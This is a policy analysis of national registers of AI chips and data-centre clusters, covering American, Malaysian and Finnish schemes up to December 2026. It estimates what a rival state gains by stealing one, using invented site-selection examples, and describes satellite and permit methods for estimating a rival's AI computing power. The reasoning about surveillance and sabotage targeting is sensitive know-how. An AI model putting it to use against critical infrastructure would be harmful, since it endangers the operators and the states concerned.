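# What a Rival State Could Learn from a Stolen National Register of AI Chips and Clusters

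## What a national register of AI chips and clusters would record

A national register of AI chips and clusters is a list, kept by a government or someone acting for it, of the specialised processors that train and run artificial intelligence and the data centres that house them. Some designs also require developers to report their largest training runs in advance. The idea is recent. The United States drafted a detailed version in 2024 and revoked the order behind it a few months later. By the end of 2026, Finland, Malaysia and several bodies in Washington were each collecting, or proposing to collect, some of this information, for reasons ranging from chip smuggling to the electricity supply.

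A rival state's intelligence service could use such a record to learn where the largest clusters are, how quickly capacity is growing and when a developer plans to start a big run. A state considering sabotage could also use it to compare sites. This applies to any pair of rivals, including the United States if it obtained stolen Chinese records. How much the thief gains depends first on what officials record, and under most schemes so far they would record less than the word "register" suggests.

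### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for video games, and the American company Nvidia designs the best known of them. A cluster is a set of these chips connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. Ten thousand chips in separate offices without such a network are not a cluster. One data centre may hold several clusters, and an operator can also join machines in different buildings into one cluster.

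The biggest clusters exist for training runs. An AI model's weights are numbers that start with no useful pattern. During training, the chips repeatedly adjust the weights against a body of data until the model performs well. A draft rule from the US Commerce Department (Federal Register, 2024) defined training broadly enough to include later fine-tuning as well as the first long pass over the data. A frontier training run is one near the largest scale any developer has reached.

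Two easily confused units measure all this. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster can work. The Commerce draft follows the usual convention of counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

Analysts add up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which came out in 2022. A chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. The H100's "dense" speed is about 989 trillion (roughly 10^15) operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which the chip reaches only when half the numbers it multiplies are zeros that it can skip. The Commerce draft excludes that higher figure.

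### Why governments want them

A chip register lists each chip or batch of chips with its owner, its transfers and sometimes its location. Export officials want one to help detect smuggling. The US government bars the sale of the best American chips to China and suspects that some arrive there through third countries. A list of who bought each chip and where it is now would show which ones have gone missing.

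Each entry in a cluster register lists the location, operator and computing power of a data centre or a group of linked chips. Defence officials might use the register to judge what national industry can do, and energy officials might use it to judge how many power lines that industry will need.

A training-run notice is a report to a government that a developer is training, or plans to train, a model using more than a set amount of computation. The concern is what the finished model could do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, gave the examples of assisting in cyberattacks and helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons when it announced its draft in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The European Union's AI Act also provides for notices, with a lower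 threshold.

The fields in the register depend on these purposes. A customs investigator needs the product number and the buyer's name, while a grid planner needs a forecast of electricity demand and may not care who owns the chips.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

The fullest American design combined a cluster register with training-run notices. It began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. The department also had to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, including each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied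 for its legal authority on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from industry to judge whether it can support the national defence.

Two thresholds decided who had to report. One was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The other was a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second between its machines. In H100s, at dense 16-bit speed, the cluster threshold works out as follows:

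10^20 operations per second ÷ 10^15 operations per second per chip = 10^5 chips, or about 100,000 H100s

However, the draft does not specify a number format. The H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 chips would reach the same threshold. A company with 70,000 chips could have argued in good faith, based on the slower format, that it had nothing to report.

The notices would have picked up some developers whose clusters were too small to report. A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At 40% of the maximum, a reasonable rule of thumb for real runs, it would take about a month. A cluster one fifth the size, which would not have to be reported, could still complete the run in about five months.

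A company above either threshold would have emailed BIS its plans for the next six months on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. For seven quarters after its last reportable activity, the company would have had to keep confirming that it had nothing to report. Because each notice covered six months and notices were due every three, most plans would have appeared in two consecutive notices, and anyone who held the whole series could have seen which plans had been delayed.

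What the answers would have contained takes some care to establish. The introduction to the draft repeats the order's demand for location and computing power. The text of the regulation does not. It lists the topics that BIS's questions must address:

- training activities, under way or planned, and the physical and cyber protections around them
- who owns and holds the weights of each model, and how they protect them
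- results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do harm
- other matters of safety, reliability or national security

The list was a minimum, and the order required location and computing power, so BIS would almost certainly have asked for both. Neither the list nor the order included chip counts, tenants or electricity use.

In its Federal Register notice, BIS described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it. Companies' answers were also confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which forbids officials to publish or disclose them unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. This protects the information from competitors and journalists, but not from a foreign intelligence service that gets into the system.

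BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, though it expected the number to grow. The resulting file would have been short, so a thief would not have had to search it for the important names. The government already had some of the information from a mandatory survey that BIS sent on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The draft rule would have made that one-time survey recurring.

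The series never started. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, while the rule was still a draft, and no final version is known to have followed. The Defense Production Act is still law, and BIS holds its powers under the act through an older executive order, so a later administration could ask the same questions again. The revocation also did not by itself erase the answers companies gave in the 2024 survey.

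### Records that grew out of export controls

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in data centres abroad. Washington's next large collection of data came from its attempt to stop this. Under a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers now need a licence to send controlled chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP).

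TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100's TPP is about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the new threshold of 12 million equals 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA (2026) gives the same figure, citing the technology site TechCrunch. The 2024 draft would not have covered anything below about 100,000 chips. The comparison is rough, since the new threshold counts computing power available to restricted customers and the old one counted whole clusters, but it shows how much lower the export controls' threshold is.

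Some of the records from this rule go to the Commerce Department. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Those exempt shipments require a monthly report. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report gives the parties and their ultimate parents, the ultimate destination, any additional end users, the export classification, the product name and stock number, the TPP, the quantity and the date. Although BIS did not design the reports as a register of clusters, someone who added up the monthly quantities by end user would get a fair picture of what American companies were building in those five countries. It would leave out chips that arrived before November 2026.

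Companies keep other records themselves. Exporters must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them, and must assume the worst if the data centre will not say. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that operators may need to know about their customers' customers, and that data centres already serving Chinese companies on a significant scale must hold a licence by 17 February 2027. The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites that networking turns into a single pooled resource. Operators will have to work out which of their sites they run this way, and will probably record it. No public register contains the names of tenants or the map of linked sites, and this information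 will mostly be in private files at many firms. That makes it harder to steal all at once, though some of the firms will guard it less well than a ministry would.

The US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Senator Tom Cotton originally introduced it, would have allowed the Secretary of Commerce to keep a chip register but not required it. The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, and exporters would have had to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or with the wrong user. The register would have recorded the location and current end user of each of these chips.

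Representative Bill Huizenga offered a longer version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), allows a year instead of 180 days and accepts substitutes for electronic tracking, such as periodic on-site inventories or attestations from a trusted American company. It keeps the clause about the record. It also bars the department from applying any of these requirements to chips inside the United States, so a rival that stole this register would learn about American chips in Malaysia or the Gulf but not about clusters in the United States.

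By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Later that month Cotton called on Congress to pass it. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, wrote that it would mainly require chipmakers to track advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. In early December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to the measure, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The final text was not yet public, and Congress had yet to vote. It was also undecided how precisely the register would record a chip's location. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, wanted each exported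 chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", which is much less precise than a street address.

Nvidia is acting before the law requires it to. Eastland reports that the company will require some of its foreign customers, the specialist cloud providers known as neoclouds, to run software that can track the location of their processors for US government audits. Nvidia could end up keeping what is in effect a register of chips.

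Malaysia, one of the five countries under the November rule, is preparing its own disclosure scheme, which will require data centres to declare how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that the requirement covers only GPUs under US export controls, so the total will understate how many the country has. His ministry was still gathering information about customers in late November. Royce Tan, an analyst in the same article, says many operators are in effect landlords who supply the building and its power and may not know who finally uses the machines, so the ministry's customer information will probably have gaps. Another ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027.

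### Records that grew out of energy planning

Finland's draft register covers buildings in great detail but does not cover chips. The National Emergency Supply Agency would keep it. According to Mondaq (2026), a legal news site, the duty to register would start at 0.5 megawatts of computing equipment. That is enough power for roughly 400 H100s with their servers, at about 1.3 kilowatts each, though the draft does not distinguish AI chips from a bank's ordinary servers.

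Operators would report each site's name and location, who owns it, who controls it and its intended use. They would also report its construction schedule, floor area, installed computing load and maximum grid connection, estimate its electricity demand for the next five years, and describe its backup power and on-site generation. New projects would have to register after the investment decision and before building work begins. Sites already under construction or in operation would have to register by 30 June 2027. Operators would generally have to report material changes within 30 days.

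A five-year forecast extends much further than the six months in the American draft, though it is less precise. The agency would also share certain information with other national and local authorities, which is sensible for planning but creates more copies of it. The ministry took comments until 2 October 2026 and intended the law to take effect on 1 January 2027.

On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, proposed a survey of every American data centre of at least 1 megawatt. It expects 1,400 responses a year, starting in 2027, and will take comments until 26 January 2027. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the notice does not list the questions and leaves open whether answering will be compulsory. Three voluntary pilot surveys earlier in 2026, in Texas, Washington state and the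 area around Washington, DC, covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling.

Under a statistical confidentiality law, the EIA would publish only aggregates, but it would hold each facility's answers. Those answers describe the previous year. That delay hardly matters for a national average, but a large AI site can go from bare ground to operation in a year.

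### Which scheme collects what

None of these schemes is a complete national register of chips and clusters, and the American ones combined would not be one either. The chip rule and the Chip Security Act cover chips abroad, while the energy survey is domestic but mainly covers electricity. Another government, such as China's, may keep a fuller, unannounced record.

The table lists what each scheme would collect, based on published texts and official statements up to early December 2026. "Unknown" means that the authorities have not yet said. Only the 2024 draft would collect information on planned training runs and on the protections around a developer's models. The information on protections may be the most dangerous if stolen.

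| Field | Commerce draft, 2024 | US chip rule, November 2026 | Chip Security Act | Malaysia | Finland | US energy survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Never took effect | In force since 19 November 2026 | Awaiting a vote in the defence bill | In preparation | Draft, intended start 1 January 2027 | Proposed, first survey in 2027 |
| Location | Yes, under the executive order | Ultimate destination of each reported shipment | Yes, for exported chips, if Commerce keeps the record | Unknown | Yes | Probably, since answers are per facility |
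| Operator | Yes | Parties to the shipment and their parents | Current end user | Yes, as the declaring party | Yes, with owner and controlling entities | Probably, as the respondent |
| Tenant | No | Additional end users; customer checks stay in company files | Only where the tenant is the end user | Being gathered | No, only intended use | Unknown |
| Chip count | No, total computing power instead | Yes, with product and TPP | Yes, in effect, for exported chips | Yes, for GPUs under US controls | No | Unknown; pilots asked about servers |
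| Electrical power | No | No | No | Consumption | Installed load, grid connection, five-year forecast | Consumption |
| Planned expansion | Yes, six months ahead | No | No | Unknown | Yes, with schedule | Unknown |
| Planned runs | Yes, above 10^26 operations | No | No | None announced | No | None announced |
| Security measures | Yes, physical and cyber | No | Only the chip's own security mechanism | None announced | No | None announced |

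## How to judge what stolen records are worth

A stolen record is worth something to a rival only if the rival makes a better decision with it than without it. Suppose a spy obtains the address of a data centre that the operator announced in a press release last year. The file may carry a secrecy stamp, but the rival will do exactly what it would have done anyway. Decision theorists call this difference the value of information:

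marginal value = expected result of the best decision made with the record − expected result of the best decision made with everything the rival already knew

"Expected" means averaged over the possibilities, weighted by their probability. The rival's existing knowledge includes secrets as well as information from open sources. A large intelligence service has its own informants, intercepted messages and satellites, so comparing a register with open sources alone will usually overstate what the rival gained from the theft.

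The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried this calculation on nuclear forces during the Cold War. Oldham's *A Value for Information*, a declassified article from the agency, describes simulated wars in which the American planner had to target Soviet forces using an estimate that was wrong by a chosen percentage. Analysts then reran the war with the same weapons and the correct figures, and counted the fall in damage to the United States as the value of the correction. They also tested how precisely the planner needed to know the location of Soviet missile sites. Once the average error fell to about 1,500 feet (460 metres), removing the rest made no difference, whichever side struck first. With far smaller and more accurate American weapons and much tougher Soviet sites, the limit fell to about 300 feet. By this measure, more exact coordinates had no value to the American planner beyond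 that limit, even though the Soviet Union had every reason to keep them secret.

### Sensitive facts that add little

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies took many maps and images offline in case they helped terrorists. Two federal mapping bodies asked the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, how much the public material would have helped an attacker. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) describes two tests: whether an attacker could use the information, and whether the attacker could get it elsewhere. The researchers applied both tests to 629 federal datasets that they judged most likely to describe critical sites. Fewer than 6% looked useful, and fewer than 1% (at most six datasets) looked both useful and hard to replace. They found none that an attacker would have needed.

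Baker and colleagues also distinguish choosing and locating a target from planning an attack. Information for the first is abundant, but planning an attack takes current details of a site's interior and security, which are rarely public. The descriptions of physical and cyber protections that the Commerce Department wanted in 2024 are this scarce kind of information, unlike a data centre's address.

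These percentages do not apply to a register of AI clusters. The full RAND report left out information the government withholds from the public and any new sensitive information that someone might create by combining sources, and a confidential register is both. The two tests still apply to the register, field by field.

American energy law makes a similar distinction. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020), a rule on which documents the agency keeps from the public, protects engineering and design details that could help someone plan an attack. Its definition of critical energy infrastructure information excludes anything that "simply" gives a facility's general location. Members of the public who want a protected document must explain, among other things, whether other available information would serve the same purpose,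 which is close to asking for the document's marginal value.

### An invented example with 20 sites

The numbers in this example are invented. A state has 20 AI data centres. Four large ones each hold 15% of its computing power, for a total of 60%, and 16 small ones each hold 2.5%, for a total of 40%. A rival has enough satellite time and analysts to watch four sites closely, and it wants those four to cover as much computing power as possible.

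If the rival chooses at random, each pick covers 100% ÷ 20 = 5% on average, and four picks cover 20%.

Now suppose that open sources make each pick a large site with probability 0.75:

average per pick = 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 2.5% = 11.875%

four picks = 4 × 11.875% = 47.5%

This is the same coverage as three large sites and one small one. With an accurate register, the rival picks all four large sites and covers 4 × 15% = 60%.

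The register's marginal value is only 12.5 percentage points, because the rival reaches 60% with it and could have reached 47.5% without stealing anything. The register seems to be worth 40 points if compared with random choice instead.

The result depends heavily on the 0.75. If p is the probability that open sources lead the rival to a large site on each pick, then:

coverage without the register = 4 × (15p + 2.5(1 − p)) = 10 + 50p

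marginal value of the register = 60 − (10 + 50p) = 50(1 − p)

| Probability p that each pick is a large site | Coverage from open sources | Coverage with the register | Marginal value, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (random choice) | 20% | 60% | 40 |
| 0.50 | 35% | 60% | 25 |
| 0.75 | 47.5% | 60% | 12.5 |
| 0.90 | 55% | 60% | 5 |
| 1.00 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

A stolen register is most useful to a rival when open sources are no better than guessing, or even worse than guessing if the register's owner has drawn attention to the wrong sites. A rival therefore gains more by stealing from a secretive state than from one whose permits are public and whose companies advertise their data centres.

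The stolen register is useful when a rival must choose which sites to watch, the sites differ in size, and the rival cannot tell from outside which are the largest. If all 20 sites were the same size, any four would cover 20% and the register would add nothing. It would also add nothing if the rival could watch all 20.

Oldham suggested valuing information by the cost of the extra forces that would have produced the same improvement. In the example, the rival's first four picks leave 52.5% of the computing power in 16 unwatched sites, or about 3.3% each. If it chose further sites at random, it would need about four more to gain the same 12.5 points and reach 60%. The register would therefore save the rival roughly the cost of doubling its surveillance, which is a good deal more than a 12.5-point gain might seem to be worth.

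A stolen register that helps only a little on average can still be decisive for a rival that must find every large site. If the four picks succeed or fail independently, the chance that open sources lead to all four large sites is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 32%. Even at p = 0.9, it is only about 66%. With an accurate register, it is 100%.

### What an official record adds to scattered facts

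A rival can use a complete register to check whether the biggest cluster it knows of is the biggest in the country, which it cannot learn from a single leaked address. The register also puts the sites in common units. Companies describe their data centres in megawatts, chips or dollars, and often give the figure for a finished campus when only one building is running. An analyst can convert these figures, but every conversion adds error.

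The law also gives companies a reason to answer truthfully, which makes the records more useful to a thief as well as to the regulator. Companies write press releases to impress investors and may keep them vague so that competitors have to guess, but an operator that misleads a government can face penalties. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose national registers of the most capable AI models and recommend fining developers a percentage of their annual turnover if they do not comply. They expect that without penalties such a register might be neither accurate nor useful, because developers have good reasons to avoid reporting.

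McKernon and colleagues would have developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year, and the Commerce draft includes quarterly notices. In either case, a thief could compare successive updates to see which plans had slipped, whereas news reports tend to cover a plan's announcement but not its delay.

A register can also show that something is probably not there, which is very hard to learn from outside. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a rival sees a 20% chance that a certain company is hiding a large cluster. The rival's own searches would find such a cluster half the time, and they have found nothing. The chance that it exists falls to:

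(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11%

If a register lists 90% of such clusters and has no entry for this one, the register alone brings the chance down further:

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

A rival could then stop searching and use its satellites elsewhere. It might also stop worrying about a secret project that never existed.

Lastly, a stolen register shows what the government that keeps it knows, which satellites can't reveal. If a rival has photographed a large cluster and finds no entry for it, either the site is exempt or officials have missed it. For chips, this may be the most valuable information in the register. A Chinese agency that stole an American chip register could see which smuggled chips American officials knew were missing and which they still believed were in Malaysia. An American agency that stole the Chinese equivalent could see how many smuggled chips,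 if any, Chinese companies had declared to their government.

### What makes a stolen copy worth less

All of this assumes that the file is accurate and current, but files go out of date. Grum (1977) analyzed how information loses value mathematically in *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, a Stanford dissertation funded by the US military. He concluded that the value of information about a changing situation inevitably declines, and declines fastest at first. He also mentions an estimate that strategic intelligence in wartime loses 10% of its value a month, though he calls it an empirical observation at best. At that rate, about half the value would be left after six months and 28% after a year.

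The 20-site example shows how quickly a stolen list can go out of date. Suppose each large site on the list has a 10% chance every quarter of losing its place in the top four to a site that the list shows as small. A rival relying on the list alone would cover 55% after one quarter, 50.5% after two and about 46.5% after three, which is less than the 47.5% it could get from up-to-date open sources. A sensible rival would use both, so the old list would still help it decide where to look first.

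Fields in the register age at different speeds. An address stays correct as long as the building stands. A figure for computing power can be out of date within months, because operators keep adding chips. The planned start date of a training run is worthless as a warning once the run has begun. The faster a field ages, the more a thief needs continued access to the system instead of one copy. Grum found that, under certain conditions, the best policy is to collect fresh information at regular intervals, which a spy with lasting access to a ministry's network could do.

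A ranking of sites can still be correct despite large reporting errors if the sites differ enough in size. The Commerce draft did not specify a number format, so one operator could have reported half the figure that another did for the same machines. In the example, even if the figure for every large site were halved to 7.5% and the figure for every small one doubled to 5%, the rival would still pick the right four. Such errors would do much more damage to an estimate of the country's total computing power, or to a ranking of sites that are close in size.

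Missing sites are a worse problem. Governments often keep military facilities off civilian lists, so a register might leave out the cluster that a rival's generals care about most. If one of the four large sites is exempt, a rival that follows the register picks three large sites and one small one and covers 47.5%. It could already cover that much using open sources, so the theft gains it nothing. The exemption also means that the rival can no longer treat a missing entry as evidence that no cluster exists.

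The owner can do the same damage on purpose by planting false entries. Each time the rival watches a small site listed as large instead of a real large one, its coverage falls by 12.5 percentage points. With two such entries in its top four, the rival covers 35% and would have done better without the register. A false entry can also alert the owner to the theft if nobody without the file would take an interest in that site.

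Deception also creates problems for the owner. Officials who plan power lines or look for smuggled chips need correct figures, so someone must keep an accurate copy, which a spy could steal too. A rival can also use satellite images to check whether a building of the right size stands at a listed address. The images will not show how many racks are full or who rents them, so a careful owner would falsify the entries about what is inside. Even if every entry is genuine, a thief that suspects tampering must spend time and satellite passes on checking, which makes the file less valuable.

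Once the owner discovers the theft, it can replace passwords, reschedule a training run and post more guards within days or weeks. It cannot move a large data centre, so the location stays useful to the thief long after the stolen passwords and schedules are out of date. To keep the other records useful, the thief has to keep the theft secret, which may mean not using the information when doing so would reveal the theft.

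The owner of a register can lose more from a theft than the thief gains. If a ministry learns that someone has copied its register, it may spend heavily on protecting sites that the rival had known about for years. That spending is a cost of the leak and a reason to guard the register, but it is not part of the register's marginal value to the rival.

### The dispute over what governments should collect

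Writers on AI policy disagree about how much of this information governments should hold. McKernon and colleagues advise against requiring developers to report detailed information about their hardware. They fear that a list of locations would turn data centres into targets for attack, sabotage or espionage, and that details of the equipment's type and amount would help hackers. They also expect developers to resist, and they see no clear, immediate use for the details in government. They acknowledge that governments keep sensitive records on nuclear plants and chemical factories, but point to failures such as the 2015 breach of US government personnel files. They cite an opposing view on locations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, which recommends recording both how many chips AI companies use and where the computing power physically is.

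They do want developers to report the total capacity, in FLOP/s, of the clusters that train and run their models, and to name any cloud provider they use. They also suggest, less firmly, asking for the number and make of the chips. A total, they argue, gives regulators a rough measure of what a developer's models could do, and it doesn't reveal sensitive details of the hardware set-up. It also hides the size of each site when a developer's machines are spread over a dozen places. But leaving out the addresses protects a site only if its address is hard to find. If nearly all of a developer's machines are on one famous campus, the total is roughly that campus's capacity, and a rival that already has the address from a newspaper now knows the capacity too.

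Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, criticizes the House version of the Chip Security Act. He warns that chips fitted with beacons or "call home" features would leave a worldwide digital trail that could "broadcast sensitive locations" instead of protecting them. He also thinks smugglers could easily fake the signals or switch them off. If he is right, the record would be wrong mainly about smuggled chips, and a thief would still get an accurate map of law-abiding operators' sites. That map would be the useful part for China, which has other ways to learn about chips its own companies smuggled in. Under the Huizenga text, the map would cover only sites abroad.

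How much harm a theft would do depends on how precise the recorded locations are. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a coarser method in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). Each chip exchanges a short signal with servers in known places, and the delay gives the greatest possible distance between them. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. That can be enough to confirm that the chip is not in China, but it does not give a street address. Relaying the answer only adds delay, so it cannot make a distant chip look close. Someone who stole a register of such results would learn roughly which country each chip was in. Hoefer's warning applies much more strongly to a register of exact coordinates.

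Supporters of a register reply more simply to both warnings that the large sites are already public. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, permits and a grid connection, and anyone can buy satellite pictures of it. In terms of the example, supporters are claiming that p is close to 1, in which case a stolen list of locations would add very little. But their argument depends on what outsiders can see, so it is much weaker for medium-sized clusters in ordinary-looking buildings, and weaker still for tenants, planned runs and security arrangements.

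Measurement could settle much of this disagreement. An auditor who knew the true figures for, say, 50 sites could ask analysts to rank them by computing power using only open sources. If the analysts' top ten contained nine of the real top ten, that country's register would add little to what open sources already show. If it contained only five, McKernon and colleagues would have a strong case for keeping capacity and location in separate files. The auditor should also record how long analysts took to notice each cluster after it started up, since a register might reveal it a year earlier. The sample would have to include sites whose owners had tried to avoid attention, because testing only famous campuses would make open sources look better than they are.

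Only a government or a group of cooperating companies has the true figures for such a test. But court cases and financial filings sometimes reveal how many chips a company had on a given date, and outsiders could run a rougher test by comparing those numbers with estimates that analysts published before the disclosure.

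## Finding a rival's largest clusters

An auditor who ran such a test would have to answer four questions about each cluster: where the building is, whether it holds AI chips, how many it holds and who uses them. For large sites, open sources are good evidence of location but poor evidence of who uses the chips. The most thorough public attempt to answer all four questions is a database by Epoch AI, an American research group that tracks the growth of AI. It covers 99 AI data centres, most of them in the United States, with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment.

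### Four questions in one

Large data centres are easy to find in satellite images. Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* describes a study, published in November 2026, in which researchers led by Harvard's school of public health used such images to list 403 "hyperscale" data centres across the United States. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, uses them to follow 93 large "AI factories" that companies are building or expanding. A stolen register would reveal few new addresses for buildings of this size once they are standing. It could reveal some earlier, because Finland's draft requires operators to register before construction begins, when there is no building for a satellite to detect.

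The rival must next work out which buildings hold AI chips. Many of the 403 hyperscale sites mainly serve ordinary cloud computing. AI servers use far more power in the same floor space, so their buildings need far more cooling equipment, which analysts can usually see. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. Those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers than the others, so Cottier and Bye (2026) concluded in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that the zone probably holds no powerful AI chips. The same reasoning would fail for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. A register of AI clusters would show which buildings hold AI chips, but Finland's energy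 register would not, because it covers all computing equipment.

Estimating the number of chips in a cluster takes a longer chain of estimates, described below. A rival with a stolen register that records chip numbers or total computing power would be able to replace most of that chain with one figure from the operator.

Who uses the chips is the hardest question to answer. In Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the entry for a site in Nebraska, the owner is known but the listed user, Google DeepMind, is labelled "speculative". Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a Chinese site has 123,000 H100-equivalents and lists ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, as both owner and user of the chips, but marks both as speculative. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from Oracle, Amazon and others, and the parties often keep secret which site serves which customer. A stolen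 register could add more on this question than on any other, but only if officials had collected tenants' names, which most of the schemes so far would not do.

### From cooling fans to a number of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts usually start with a news report, a company announcement or a social media post, which may name only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the area, found a large patch of freshly cleared land and recognized the building design from an Amazon site in Indiana. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are detailed enough to show cleared land and new roofs. To count cooling fans, the analysts buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

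Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses ends up as heat, so a building's cooling capacity is a guide to the power of the machines inside. Epoch took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on features visible from above: the type of unit, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The analysts then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

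IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

Google's site in Omaha provided a rare check on the first part of this calculation. One building there has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model put their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons a minute can carry away 4,396 watts:

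144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%.

American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity suggests the site's peak power. This estimate is becoming less reliable, because the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup than they would need to run at full power. Permit applications may also include the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned.

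Grid operators publish some large new connections, and companies sometimes disclose a site's total power. These figures include cooling and other equipment, so an analyst has to divide them by the ratio of total power to IT power to estimate the power available for computing. Epoch assumes a ratio of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. At a ratio of 1.4, a site with 140 megawatts in total would have about 100 megawatts for computing. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

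The last step is to turn power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and other computing equipment

If nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch infers it from the owner, the building's opening date and estimates of which chips that owner had recently bought. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye estimated from the cooling equipment that four buildings had 286 megawatts of IT capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* allows for empty racks by multiplying the capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider development zone. That leaves about 170 megawatts for the three buildings already running. From Huawei's estimated sales, it infers that this power supplied about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

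The result was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. With an entry in a Chinese chip register, the only remaining uncertainty would be from errors or deliberate misreporting by Huawei.

### How much of the world this method covers

Epoch expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 100 megawatts means between about 71 and 140 megawatts. When analysts could compare the cooling model's estimates with other figures, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. But they had already used the same figures to adjust the model, so it may be less accurate at a new site. Analysts can also misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building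 of that size.

All of these errors concern power. Uncertainty about the type of chip and the number of empty racks comes on top.

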